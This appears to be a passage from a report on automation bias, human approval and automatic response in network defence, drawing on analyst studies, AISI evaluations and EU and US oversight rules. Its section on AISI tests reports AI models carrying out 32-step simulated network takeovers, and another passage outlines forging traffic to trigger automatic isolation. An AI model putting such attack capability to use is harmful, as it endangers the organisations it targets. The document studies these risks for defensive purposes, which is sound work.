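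These figures are rough because they assume the analysts' error rates would hold in other organisations. Bono also works for Microsoft and was testing its product before general release. The finding that the program's wrong verdicts nearly tripled the number of missed attacks deserves more weight than the gains in speed, because a company is unlikely to invent a result that reflects badly on its own product.

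Non-experts responded to advice differently. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people to recognise phishing emails and 24 people with a computing background to recognise intrusions in network traffic records. Participants worked on some cases alone and on others with a language model. The study reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall with both missed attacks and false alarms.

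| Task | Model alone | People alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Intrusions | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Across both tasks, participants followed the model's advice to correct a wrong answer 28 times. They abandoned a right answer for wrong advice 8 times and kept a wrong answer despite right advice 14 times. Under-reliance therefore caused more errors than over-reliance, but the model was right much more often than wrong, so participants had more chances to ignore good advice.

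Some of the gain on intrusions may come from practice, because everyone did that task alone first. The size of the gain is also uncertain because each person judged only two cases in each condition. The models, Llama2-7B for phishing and GPT-4 for intrusions, are several generations old.

### What analysts ask for at work

In experiments, people must give a verdict on every case, but at work analysts can ignore the program or ask it for something else. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. An SOC is a security operations centre, where staff watch for attacks and respond to them. Between May 2023 and March 2024, the analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4, which had no access to the company's internal security systems.

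The largest group of queries, 31%, concerned computer commands, such as what a command found on a customer's machine would do. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, and 11% concerned code. Only about 4% were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to interpret evidence and made the decisions themselves.

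An analyst who asked only what a command did could still receive a verdict, because the model's explanations often pointed out suspicious behaviour and suggested what to do next. If the explanation left out the dangerous part of the command, the analyst might close the case without having asked for advice. The study did not measure whether the model's answers or the analysts' decisions were right.

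Usage grew from fewer than 10 queries a day in mid-2023 to more than 30 in early 2024, with one analyst sending nearly a fifth of the total. A few analysts stopped using the model after it gave wrong answers or refused a request, while two others kept using it for months despite apparent errors. The first group may have given up too quickly and the second may have been too forgiving, or both may have judged correctly for their own tasks. Nobody can tell which analysts had calibrated trust without a record of how often the model was right on each kind of question.

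More recent interviews suggest that practitioners worry about the error that Bono measured. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers and managers, between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as analysing an incident. False alarms have long been the main burden in security operations, but the interviewees expected attacks missed through over-reliance to become the greater danger as they delegated more to language models.

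The interviewers asked participants to assess five listed risks, including over-reliance, so the study is weak evidence of how readily practitioners think of over-reliance unprompted. What participants said about their reliance may also differ from what they do late in a night shift. Commercial pressure could widen that difference, since participants said that competition left them few alternatives to adopting the models.

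### A recommender on a campus network

None of these studies involved advice about how to arrange a network. *CRUSOE* describes the closest example, a set of tools of the same name that Husák, Sadlek and colleagues installed on a network with more than 40,000 users at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic. The tools apply the method that Javorník and colleagues had proposed for the trauma centre. They find every arrangement that still supports the mission, then recommend the one an attacker is least likely to disrupt.

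The operator sees all the workable arrangements with their estimated risks, not just the recommended one. When the operator selects an arrangement, the screen marks in red every device it would block, and the network stays the same until the operator applies the change. Husák and colleagues advise against changing the network for a negligible gain, because staff would have to adjust their habits each time.

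Ten members of the university's security team, four of whom handled incidents as their job, used the tools to look up a suspicious device, search for vulnerable parts of the network and apply a recommended arrangement. In a questionnaire afterwards, all ten said the map of missions and dependencies was understandable, but they split six to four, apparently in favour, on whether they would rely on the recommendations. One wrote, "I need to better understand why the config is optimal before accepting it."

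The split is weak evidence about whether operators should rely on the recommendations. The questionnaire recorded what participants intended to do, and Husák and colleagues did not measure whether they would accept good recommendations and refuse bad ones. The participants also worked on the same team as some of the developers, which may have made them more lenient or better informed than other users.

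There were good reasons to hesitate before following CRUSOE's recommendations. The program often has only the name and main version of a device's software, so it lists vulnerabilities that may already be patched. Two of the ten participants doubted the quality of the collected data. If the program wrongly lists a server as vulnerable, it may recommend an arrangement that switches the server off. An operator with calibrated trust would rely more on a recommendation based on a confirmed flaw than on one based on a guess from a version number. The operator therefore needs to see which flaws are confirmed, because a single risk figure combines confirmed and guessed flaws.

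### Evidence from outside security

Studies in other fields are larger, and they help to explain the security results, although their error rates may not carry over.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published before mid-2023. On average, people and AI systems working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mostly in tasks that required a decision. When the person alone was better than the system, the combination tended to outperform both. When the system alone was better, the combination tended to do worse than the system, probably because people overruled good advice more often than they corrected bad advice.

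Later security experiments had mixed results. In the study by Tariq and colleagues, people using the model scored higher than either people or the model alone. In Bono's trial, a program that found 80% of attacks and was right in 80% of its alarms would have an F1 score of 0.80. Analysts who reviewed its alarms scored 0.77, while analysts working alone scored 0.53. Bono compares the combination with the analysts alone but not with the program alone, which did slightly better. The difference between the two studies fits the older pattern, since Bono's program was much better than the analysts, while the models in the other study were at most slightly better than the participants.

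Two experiments from 2026 measured each kind of error separately. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public and cadets at the US Military Academy identified aircraft with the help of advice. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice, and the cadets' background did not seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice. Training security staff to be suspicious of a program might likewise reduce how often they follow wrong advice without reducing how often they reject correct advice.

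The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the system's advice and moved their estimate across a clinical threshold. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Those 38 errors give an automation bias rate of about 7% across all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher. Time pressure did not make such errors more frequent but seemed to make them larger.

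The effort needed to reject a recommendation also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If a segmentation program let operators accept forty rules with one click but asked for a written reason for each refusal, they would probably be less likely to reject wrong rules.

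### Explanations, confidence scores and deciding first

Designers usually try to help people rely on the right recommendations by explaining each one, as the CRUSOE participants wanted. In Bono's trial, every verdict came with a reason. The reasons for the planted verdicts were false but did not obviously conflict with the emails, and analysts missed 46% of the attacks that the program had cleared. Plausible reasons were therefore not enough for analysts to catch every wrong verdict. The trial did not test verdicts without reasons, so it does not show whether the reasons helped, harmed or made no difference. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations across the older experiments.

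An explanation is more useful if the operator can check it against something else. The clinic's administrator has nothing to check if the explanation is "This rule matches normal traffic for this group of devices." If it is "This rule lets the camera reach the patient database, as it did on each of the last 30 nights," the administrator has an obvious reason to ask why a camera would need patient records.

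A confidence score is meant to help the operator decide when to look more closely, but people also respond to how confident the advice sounds. In the phishing task run by Tariq and colleagues, the odds that a participant followed the model's advice were almost five times as high when the model phrased it in definite terms. Confident wrong answers misled some participants, and others ignored correct answers that were phrased cautiously. A score can correct this only if it is accurate for the kind of case at hand and the operator takes notice of it.

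Whether accurate scores improve security decisions is still largely untested. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes showing confidence in a way that reflects the consequences of each error, and supports the idea with simulations. The researchers plan a trial with 25 people from a university and 15 practitioners. Until the results are available, the simulations show only what someone who used the scores sensibly could gain. Bono's analysts knew that the program's "not malicious" verdicts were right 95% of the time. That figure was accurate, but it did not help them find the emails the program had wrongly cleared, and it may have given them a good reason to look less hard.

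Another method is to make people decide before they see the advice. *ContextBuddy* (2025), which presents a tool for investigating security alerts, reports from earlier research that delaying the advice can reduce over-reliance but may also cause under-reliance, particularly among experienced staff who distrust the program. The pathology experiment suggests that the method has limited benefit, because the experts gave their own estimates first and still abandoned more correct judgements than they corrected errors.

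By a rough estimate from Bono's figures, analysts who don't see the program's verdict would catch about 4.2 of the 5 attacks in every 100 emails that it clears, compared with 2.7 for analysts who do. Hiding the verdict would also lead to about 20 more false alarms, so it is better only if a missed attack does more than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is plausible for an email that could let ransomware into a hospital. Bono did not test what analysts do when they decide first and then find that the program disagrees, so the real result could be better or worse than this estimate.

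*ContextBuddy* uses a fourth method, which is to show the analyst evidence for and against each type of intrusion without recommending an answer. Singh and colleagues recommend something similar, because so few of their analysts asked for a verdict. For a segmentation rule, the program could list how often a connection occurs, which staff member claims to need it and what an attacker could reach through it. This would suit a handful of important rules but not a design with several hundred, because the operator would have to weigh the evidence for each rule, which is the work the program was supposed to save.

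### Why segmentation advice is hard to learn from

People learn how much to trust most tools by seeing how the advice turns out. The security analysts at eSentire could often find out within hours whether the model had explained a command correctly, but an operator who follows advice about segmentation rarely gets that kind of feedback.

| Operator's decision | What follows | When anyone notices |
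|---|---|---|
| Accepts a sound rule that blocks a connection | An attack may fail or never spread | Usually never |
| Accepts a faulty rule that blocks a needed connection | Staff cannot work | Often within the hour |
| Rejects a sound rule that blocks a connection | A route stays open to attackers | Only after an attack, if then |
| Accepts a faulty rule that permits too much | A route stays open to attackers | Only after an attack, if then |

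Serious attacks are rare for any one organisation, which makes the benefits of a rule nearly impossible to observe. Suppose a rule would halve the clinic's chance of a serious break-in, from 10% to 5% a year. If the clinic rejects the rule, it still has a 90% chance of a year without one, which would seem to confirm the decision. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need to observe more than 400 clinics with the rule and as many without it for a year, which is more experience than any operator will ever have.

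Suppose the program recommends blocking 40 connections and permitting 40 others, and is right about 36 in each group. Within a month, the four mistaken blocking rules produce four complaints, while the 36 correct ones have no visible effect. The four mistaken permitting rules open routes that nobody needs, and nobody complains. An operator who judged by visible results would think that the blocking rules cause only trouble and the permitting rules are perfect, even though both sets are equally reliable.

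Operators are therefore likely to rely too little on advice to block and too much on advice to permit. This is an inference from how the feedback works, and none of the studies above measured it. It is consistent with Husák and colleagues' report that incident handlers are especially cautious about restrictive measures, because in the past they often could not see what a restriction would affect and a mistake could damage the team's reputation. It is also consistent with Bono's trial, where, compared with analysts working alone, wrong reassuring verdicts added far more errors than wrong alarms did. But the analysts received no feedback during the trial, so learning from complaints cannot explain their behaviour.

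After a widely reported breach, though, managers may accept every restriction for a while, including poor ones. An interface that makes rules hard to refuse would encourage managers to accept both kinds. The bias should be strongest where the same person answers the complaints and approves the rules, as at the clinic, and weaker where another team would have to explain a breach.

Operators can create some of the missing feedback themselves. Mock attackers can try the routes that a rejected rule would have closed, which takes a few days instead of years of waiting. Operators can also learn from near misses, such as when only a rule stopped an infected office computer from reaching the database. Husák and colleagues cite earlier research which found that response teams tend to review high-impact incidents and neglect near misses, although these are among the few occasions when operators can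 see a segmentation rule working.

An organisation could also use Bono's method of planting errors to measure how well its operators review rules. It could mix known faulty rules into a practice list, away from the live network, and count how many the operators reject. The clinic might use the mix from the first example, with 10 faulty rules among 100. If its administrator rejected 6 of the faulty rules and 9 of the sound ones, the true rate of catching faults could still lie anywhere between about 26% and 88%, because ten rules are a small sample. The cost ratio at which review becomes worthwhile would then lie between about 1 and 3.4. If the clinic believes that a faulty rule on the patient database would cost ten times as much as a rejected sound one, even this imprecise estimate is enough to justify reviewing every rule for that database.

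## Human approval, automatic action and responsibility

An operator can spend days reviewing a firewall rule, but may have only minutes to decide whether to disconnect a device during an attack. Some researchers therefore want programs to act without waiting for approval. That would be sensible for some decisions but reckless for others, and someone has to be responsible for mistakes whether or not a person approved the action.

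### Levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides an automated system's work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, Wagner and colleagues' search program automates the analysis and much of the choice, but does not carry out any action.

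The paper uses a ten-level scale for choosing and acting. At level 1 a person does everything, and at level 10 the program acts without any human involvement. The levels that matter most for network defence lie in between.

| Level | What the program does | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lists all the options | Every workable place for the ultrasound machine |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Three network designs for the manager to compare |
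| 4 | Recommends one | One design, with its scores |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if a person approves | A new firewall rule for the camera |
| 6 | Carries it out unless a person objects in time | Isolating the patient database after a five-minute warning |
| 7 | Acts, then reports | Isolating an infected office computer at once |

A planned redesign belongs at level 3 or 4, because the clinic has weeks to choose and somebody has to install the firewalls. A single rule change suits level 5. Emergency device isolation is the main candidate for levels 6 and 7. Above level 7, the program no longer reliably reports what it has done, so staff who lost access to the records could not tell a defensive block from a fault or an attack.

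Levels 5 and 6 can look almost identical on a screen, since both show a recommendation and wait for an answer. If the administrator doesn't respond, the program leaves the network unchanged at level 5 but carries out the recommendation at level 6, for example by disconnecting a database.

### The argument for automatic response

The argument for letting a program act without human approval depends on the claims that attacks move faster than people can decide, that waiting for approval does more harm than an occasional mistaken block, and that the program chooses well enough. Booker and Musman (2020) make a strong case for it in *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response*. They work at MITRE, and Musman also helped develop its mission impact assessment.

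They add that even a small network can present choices too complicated for a person in a hurry. Their example has two target devices, each behind a middle device that the attacker must take first. Each of the four devices has a sensor that reports it as good or bad, sometimes wrongly. At each step the defender can restore one of the middle devices to a clean state, restore everything, or wait. The scores are:

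| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| A step in which the attacker holds no target | +10 |
| Restoring one middle device | −30 |
| Restoring all devices | −50 |
| Losing a target, which ends the game | −800 |

The defender never knows for certain which devices the attacker controls. The program therefore keeps a probability for each possible state of the network, updates the probabilities after every sensor report, and chooses the action with the highest expected total score over the remaining steps. Choosing actions under this kind of uncertainty is called a partially observable Markov decision problem.

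False alarms make the choice difficult. In one version of the example, each sensor reports a clean device as bad 10% of the time. A defender who restored a middle device at every alarm would lose about 6 of the 10 points earned in each quiet step, while ignoring alarms would eventually mean losing a target. The best strategy lies between the two and depends on the whole sequence of reports. For some versions of this tiny network, a diagram of the best strategy has over 100,000 nodes and 300,000 arrows.

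Booker and Musman conclude that such subtleties are probably beyond a person who has to decide quickly, but the paper does not compare the program with human analysts. The researchers also expect simple, short responses to work well, even if they are not optimal, because most real networks are fairly flat. This gives a reason to doubt the conclusion, since an administrator could then write good responses in advance, and a fast, fairly simple program would be enough.

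The scores also matter more than the calculation. If losing a target loses 800 points, restoring a middle device for 30 points is worthwhile when it removes more than about a 4% chance of that loss. If the loss were 100 points, the threshold would be 30%. Booker and Musman say they chose the scores "somewhat arbitrarily", which is fine for a demonstration. At the clinic, the scores would determine whether the program disconnects doctors on a faint suspicion or waits for good evidence.

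A second example shows how the program can find a better response than the obvious one. An attacker steals a login, uses it to reach a file server and alters files there. Restoring the server removes the attacker, who can then return with the same login. When the researchers gave the program the option of disabling the account, it chose that instead, because it stops the attack completely. They add that this holds only if disabling accounts is not too disruptive. Disabling the account of the only doctor on duty would disrupt the clinic far more than disabling the receptionist's.

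The paper's final position is more moderate than its opening. Operators could fully automate some defensive tasks, or use automatic responses to "buy time" while analysts work out what is happening.

### Whether attacks outrun decisions

The most detailed recent evidence on attacks by AI comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16.

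A month later, a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It also solved a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven earlier models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, and found that their results rose steadily with the amount of computing they used, with no sign of a limit. An attacker who can pay for more computing can therefore expect to get further with the same model.

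These tests made the attacker's work easier. The model started with access to a network that had no defenders or defensive software, and it faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore says it cannot tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system. In May 2026 AISI was building tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, but its description of its simulated networks in July still listed the same gaps. AISI has also run several models against a copy of its own cloud system with the usual detection in place. It reports that all of them found weaknesses worth patching, although finding a weakness is a much smaller achievement than completing an attack before somebody responds.

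The results also measure ability more than speed. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an AISI estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, almost a sixfold increase in a year. Task length here means the time a human expert needs, so AISI's 16-minute time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not measure how long the model itself takes. A defender deciding whether to wait for approval needs to know how much time the attacker will actually take.

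In real intrusions, according to the security company CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report*, criminals took an average of 48 minutes to get from the first compromised device to the next, and 51 seconds in the fastest case. CrowdStrike sells rapid response, so it has a reason to publicise such figures. If they are accurate, an administrator at her desk could stop the average intruder but not the fastest, and a clinic without a night shift could stop neither at three in the morning.

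Detecting an intruder often takes much longer than responding to the alarm. Mandiant reports a median of two weeks between intrusion and detection, so saving ten minutes of approval time will rarely change the outcome. Automatic response helps most when sensors catch the intruder early, so a clinic with poor sensors would gain more by improving them first.

### What a mistaken block costs

Suppose an alarm has a probability q of being real. If it is real, waiting for a person causes extra harm D. If it is false, an automatic block causes harm B before somebody reverses it. Assuming that the person would eventually decide correctly, acting at once is better if

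q × D > (1 − q) × B, or q > B / (B + D)

The table applies this to the clinic with invented but plausible figures, in hours of lost work.

| Device and time | Harm from waiting (D) | Harm from a mistaken block (B) | Act automatically if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist's computer, daytime | 40 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| Patient database, daytime | 40 | 30 | 43% |
| Patient database, at night | 150 | 1 | 0.7% |

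If only one alarm in fifty is real, the clinic should still isolate the receptionist's computer automatically. For every real attack, it would lose 24.5 hours to the 49 false alarms but save 40. Automatically isolating the database during the day would lose 1,470 hours to save 40. At night, doing so is reasonable because nobody is using the records and nobody is there to approve the block, though this would not apply to a hospital ward that needs its records all night. The right level of automation can therefore differ between two devices on the same network, and between day and night for the same device.

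The calculation treats false alarms as accidents, but an attacker can cause them on purpose. Suppose the clinic's program isolates any device that appears to be scanning the network. An attacker on the receptionist's computer could send scanning traffic with the database server's address forged as its source. If the sensor did not detect the forgery, the program would disconnect the database and stop the clinic's work, although the attacker had never broken into the server. Even if half of past alarms were real, which would justify automatic blocking under the formula, that rate is a poor guide to alarms that an attacker can trigger at will.

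Booker and Musman's model does not account for this danger. To keep the calculation manageable, it assumes that sensor errors occur independently, and an attacker who provokes alarms violates that assumption. Under the model's scoring, a defender tricked into restoring the whole network 16 times would lose 800 points, the same penalty as for losing a target.

It is uncertain how often attackers would trigger automatic isolation to disrupt a clinic, since ransomware stops the same work and also brings in money. The clinic can still limit the damage cheaply by excluding its database from automatic isolation during surgery hours, requiring two different kinds of sensor to agree, and making each block expire after 15 minutes unless a person renews it. An attacker could use up a daily limit on automatic blocks with false alarms and then begin the real attack, so reaching the limit should alert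 a person as well as stop the program.

### Two systems built to advise defenders

It is harder to establish whether programs choose well enough, as two systems designed to recommend responses illustrate. *Cyber Fighter Associate* (Huber, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes a program for small military radio networks of battery-powered devices. The program can recommend patching a device, rewriting its faulty code, switching off the vulnerable function or cutting its connections. Its underlying software distinguishes proposals, which a person may follow or ignore, from actions, which the software carries out itself.

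The researchers tested the program on a simulated network of ten devices, where malware had an 80% chance of spreading each turn. The program patched all ten in ten operations, the fewest possible. Patching used 307.5 units of energy, about 15% less than the average of 363 across the 538 possible sequences. When the researchers marked some devices as critical to the mission, the program first protected a critical device next to the infected one and let another device become infected. A commander might well agree with that sacrifice, but it followed from a priority somebody had set beforehand.

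Huber and colleagues' test is weak evidence for automatic response. They gave the program complete information about every device, including the first infection as soon as it happened. They also paused the simulated attack while the program made each decision, so the experiment could not show whether it decides fast enough. The program always chose to patch because the simulated batteries never ran low enough to trigger any of the other three responses. The researchers call the rule for choosing among the four arbitrary. No person took part, and the program's decisions went straight to the simulator, so the experiment tested an automatic defender even though the paper presents a decision support system.

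Dondo (2018), in *Cyber Security Decision Support for Remediation in Automated Computer Network Defence*, describes a Canadian system that ranks sets of fixes, such as patches and firewall changes. It takes the sets from an attack graph and could advise on closing an attacker's routes during an incident, although the published test used a laboratory network with no attack in progress. The system rates each set on nine factors, including security benefit, cost, mission impact and whether a patch is possible. It then compares the set with an imaginary best option and an imaginary worst one:

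score = distance from worst / (distance from best + distance from worst)

A set at a distance of 0.6 from the worst option and 0.2 from the best would score 0.75. Dondo gave all nine factors equal weight, so mission impact counted no more than the availability of a repair tool. A very high mission impact lowers a set's score but does not exclude the set. A set that stopped the clinic's work could therefore still come first if it did well on the other factors.

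To compare the system with people, Dondo asked three experts, each with at least ten years' experience, to choose the best fixes in 50 cases, three times over. Each expert repeated their own choice in 72% to 92% of cases. All the experts' choices agreed in only 44% of cases, and in 32% when the system's choice was included. The 32% figure is weaker evidence against the system than it seems, because adding any judge can never raise the rate of unanimous agreement.

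Dondo treats the experts' inconsistency as a reason to automate the choice. A program does give the same answer to the same question every time, but that doesn't make the answer right. The system agreed with one expert in at least 84% of cases and with another in at most 60%. Dondo acknowledges that the study had no independently correct answers, so nobody can say which expert was right. They may have given different importance to cost and disruption. If so, the organisation had not settled its priorities, and a formula with equal weights implicitly settles them.

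Still, human performance is a low standard for programs to beat, as the errors of Bono's unaided analysts show. But the programs' results depend heavily on test conditions, and the trained defenders that Rice and colleagues tested did far worse once the attacker's habits changed. The evidence justifies automatic responses that a person can easily reverse, such as isolating one office computer, but not letting a program choose freely among all the devices and connections on a working network.

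### Emergency isolation and lasting designs

The argument for automatic action is much weaker for a lasting network design than for a response to an attack, mainly because waiting adds so little risk. During an attack, a ten-minute delay might be enough for the intruder to reach the database. Suppose instead that a new design would cut the clinic's chance of a serious break-in from 10% to 5% a year. Keeping the old network during a two-week review would add about 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a break-in, and the administrator would have time to check and test the design.

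Mistakes in an emergency isolation are also easier to undo. If the program wrongly disconnects the receptionist's computer, she complains and the administrator reconnects it. A new segmentation design changes hundreds of connections at once, and mistakes such as the blocked quarterly backup can stay hidden for months. After half a year, staff may also have got used to the new layout, so reversing it would itself disrupt their work.

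However, some isolations are hard to reverse. Disconnecting an ultrasound machine during an examination may only inconvenience the patient, but cutting a controller off from a chemical process could leave a valve in a dangerous position. Before any attack begins, the operator of such a plant should decide which connections can be cut safely. CISA's 2026 advice to build isolation points into operational technology serves this purpose. A program that may disconnect systems only at those points can make far fewer harmful mistakes than one that may disconnect anything.

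Automatic isolation still involves a human decision, but people make it earlier and for many cases at once. Someone at the clinic decides that the program may isolate any office computer for 15 minutes, and the program applies that decision at night. This standing permission is part of the lasting design, so the clinic has time to review it. The permission should expire or come up for renewal, because an office computer that is harmless to isolate this year may be running the appointment system next year.

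### When approval becomes a formality

Requiring human approval instead of allowing automatic action may do more to protect the organisation from blame than to protect the network. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviews 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight required. They follow bad advice and overrule good advice, and their involvement makes the algorithm seem more legitimate than it is. When the algorithm causes harm, the front-line worker who approved the decision is blamed, while the managers who bought the algorithm and the company that sold it escape responsibility.

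Green discusses government decisions about people, such as those in courts and public services, but the same thing could easily happen in a security team. Suppose a program sends an analyst 120 requests for approval in an eight-hour shift. She has four minutes for each if she takes no breaks and does no other work. She approves nearly all of them, and one disconnects a hospital's laboratory system. The log records her name and the time she clicked, but not that her employer had given her no realistic way to check the requests.

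Automation bias further weakens human review, but the evidence does not suggest that review is always ineffective. Analysts in Bono's trial still caught just over half of the attacks that the program had wrongly cleared. The Masaryk University team hesitated to accept recommendations it did not understand. An organisation can partly control the conditions that determine whether human approval is a real check.

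An organisation can estimate how long a proper check takes and compare that with the number of requests. If an analyst receives 120 requests in an eight-hour shift and each check takes ten minutes, the analyst can properly check at most 48. The organisation should assign the rest to more analysts, or openly automate them and record who authorised that. If one analyst has to approve all 120, the organisation runs the risks of automation without anyone having accepted them.

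The reviewer also needs the right knowledge, and one person may not have all of it. The clinic's administrator can judge whether a computer is infected but may not know that a doctor is using it to read an urgent scan. For important devices, the program should therefore show who is using them and whom to call. Dondo's results suggest that the organisation should also agree its priorities beforehand. Otherwise, if three experienced people would choose different fixes, the outcome depends on who is on duty.

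An analyst with formal authority to refuse the program's proposals may be discouraged from using it if she has to justify every refusal in writing or knows that her manager counts refusals as delays. She also needs a workable alternative. If refusing a proposal leaves an intruder on the network and she has no permission to do anything else, she will approve it. A manager could check whether analysts are free to refuse by looking at what happened to those who did, including those whose refusals turned out to be wrong.

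Records can keep responsibility with the people who made the important choices. For a new design, the clinic could keep:

- the assumptions, such as the 30 days of traffic behind the rules and the expected patching rate
- the weights for security, cost and mission impact, the limit on the number of enclaves, and who set them
- the leading designs it rejected, with reasons
- what the program showed the person who approved the design, and how long that person had

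If the design later fails, an investigator can use the record to tell whether the program calculated wrongly, a manager gave mission impact too little weight, or an administrator ignored a clear warning. The record should include the rejected options, because a decision can look careless afterwards even when every alternative was worse. For an automatic isolation, it should also identify who gave the standing permission. The clinic should not keep these files on a shared drive, because they list the network's weak points and missing defences, which would be valuable to an intruder.

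Green would not consider such measures sufficient. He proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency must first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public then reviews the justification and must approve it before the agency can adopt the algorithm. Public review suits a welfare office better than a firewall, whose details have to stay secret, but an auditor or regulator could review the justification privately. The demand for evidence applies to cyber defence too, so an organisation that relies on human approval should be able to say how many faulty recommendations its reviewers catch.

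### What binds whom

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to turning these conditions into law. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Green's criticism concerned the 2021 proposal, but it also applies to the final text, because a design that allows effective oversight doesn't guarantee that anyone will exercise it.

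These duties will probably not apply to most network defence programs. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components. A recital creates no duties or exemptions of its own, but it guides how the law is interpreted, and this one makes the legislators' intention clear. A program that only recommends firewall rules for a water company would therefore fall outside this category. If it also controlled the pumps' emergency shutdown, the company could not rely on the recital, because the program would not serve cybersecurity alone.

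The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. The National Law Review reported both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Other European law already holds people responsible for network security, whether or not a program advises them. The NIS2 Directive, which member states apply through national laws, covers many medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport. Their senior managers must approve and oversee cybersecurity measures, and can be held liable for breaches of these duties. A hospital's directors therefore cannot pass responsibility for a bad design to the analyst who approved it. The ten-device clinic is probably too small for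 NIS2, but if it is in the EU, data protection law still requires it to keep patient records secure and available.

Official guidance on industrial systems is stricter about human control than the AI Act is for cybersecurity, but it is voluntary. In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The document advises operators to keep people in charge of decisions that could affect safety, and to make sure equipment can fail safely if the AI system goes wrong. This advice applies more to disconnecting a controller than to disconnecting an office computer.

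The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also publishes voluntary guidance. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organisations define who oversees an AI system and document the oversight process. In December 2025 NIST issued a preliminary draft of a companion to its cybersecurity framework, covering how to protect AI systems, use AI for defence and resist attacks that use AI. Neither document obliges a private company to have a person approve a program's changes to a firewall.

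A contract can impose that obligation. The clinic could require its supplier to follow NIST's framework, to keep the patient database at level 5 during surgery hours, and to store the records an investigator would need. The clinic should also check the contract for a clause that makes the customer responsible for every action it approves. If the supplier's program sends more requests than the clinic's one administrator can check, that clause would shift the blame as Green describes.
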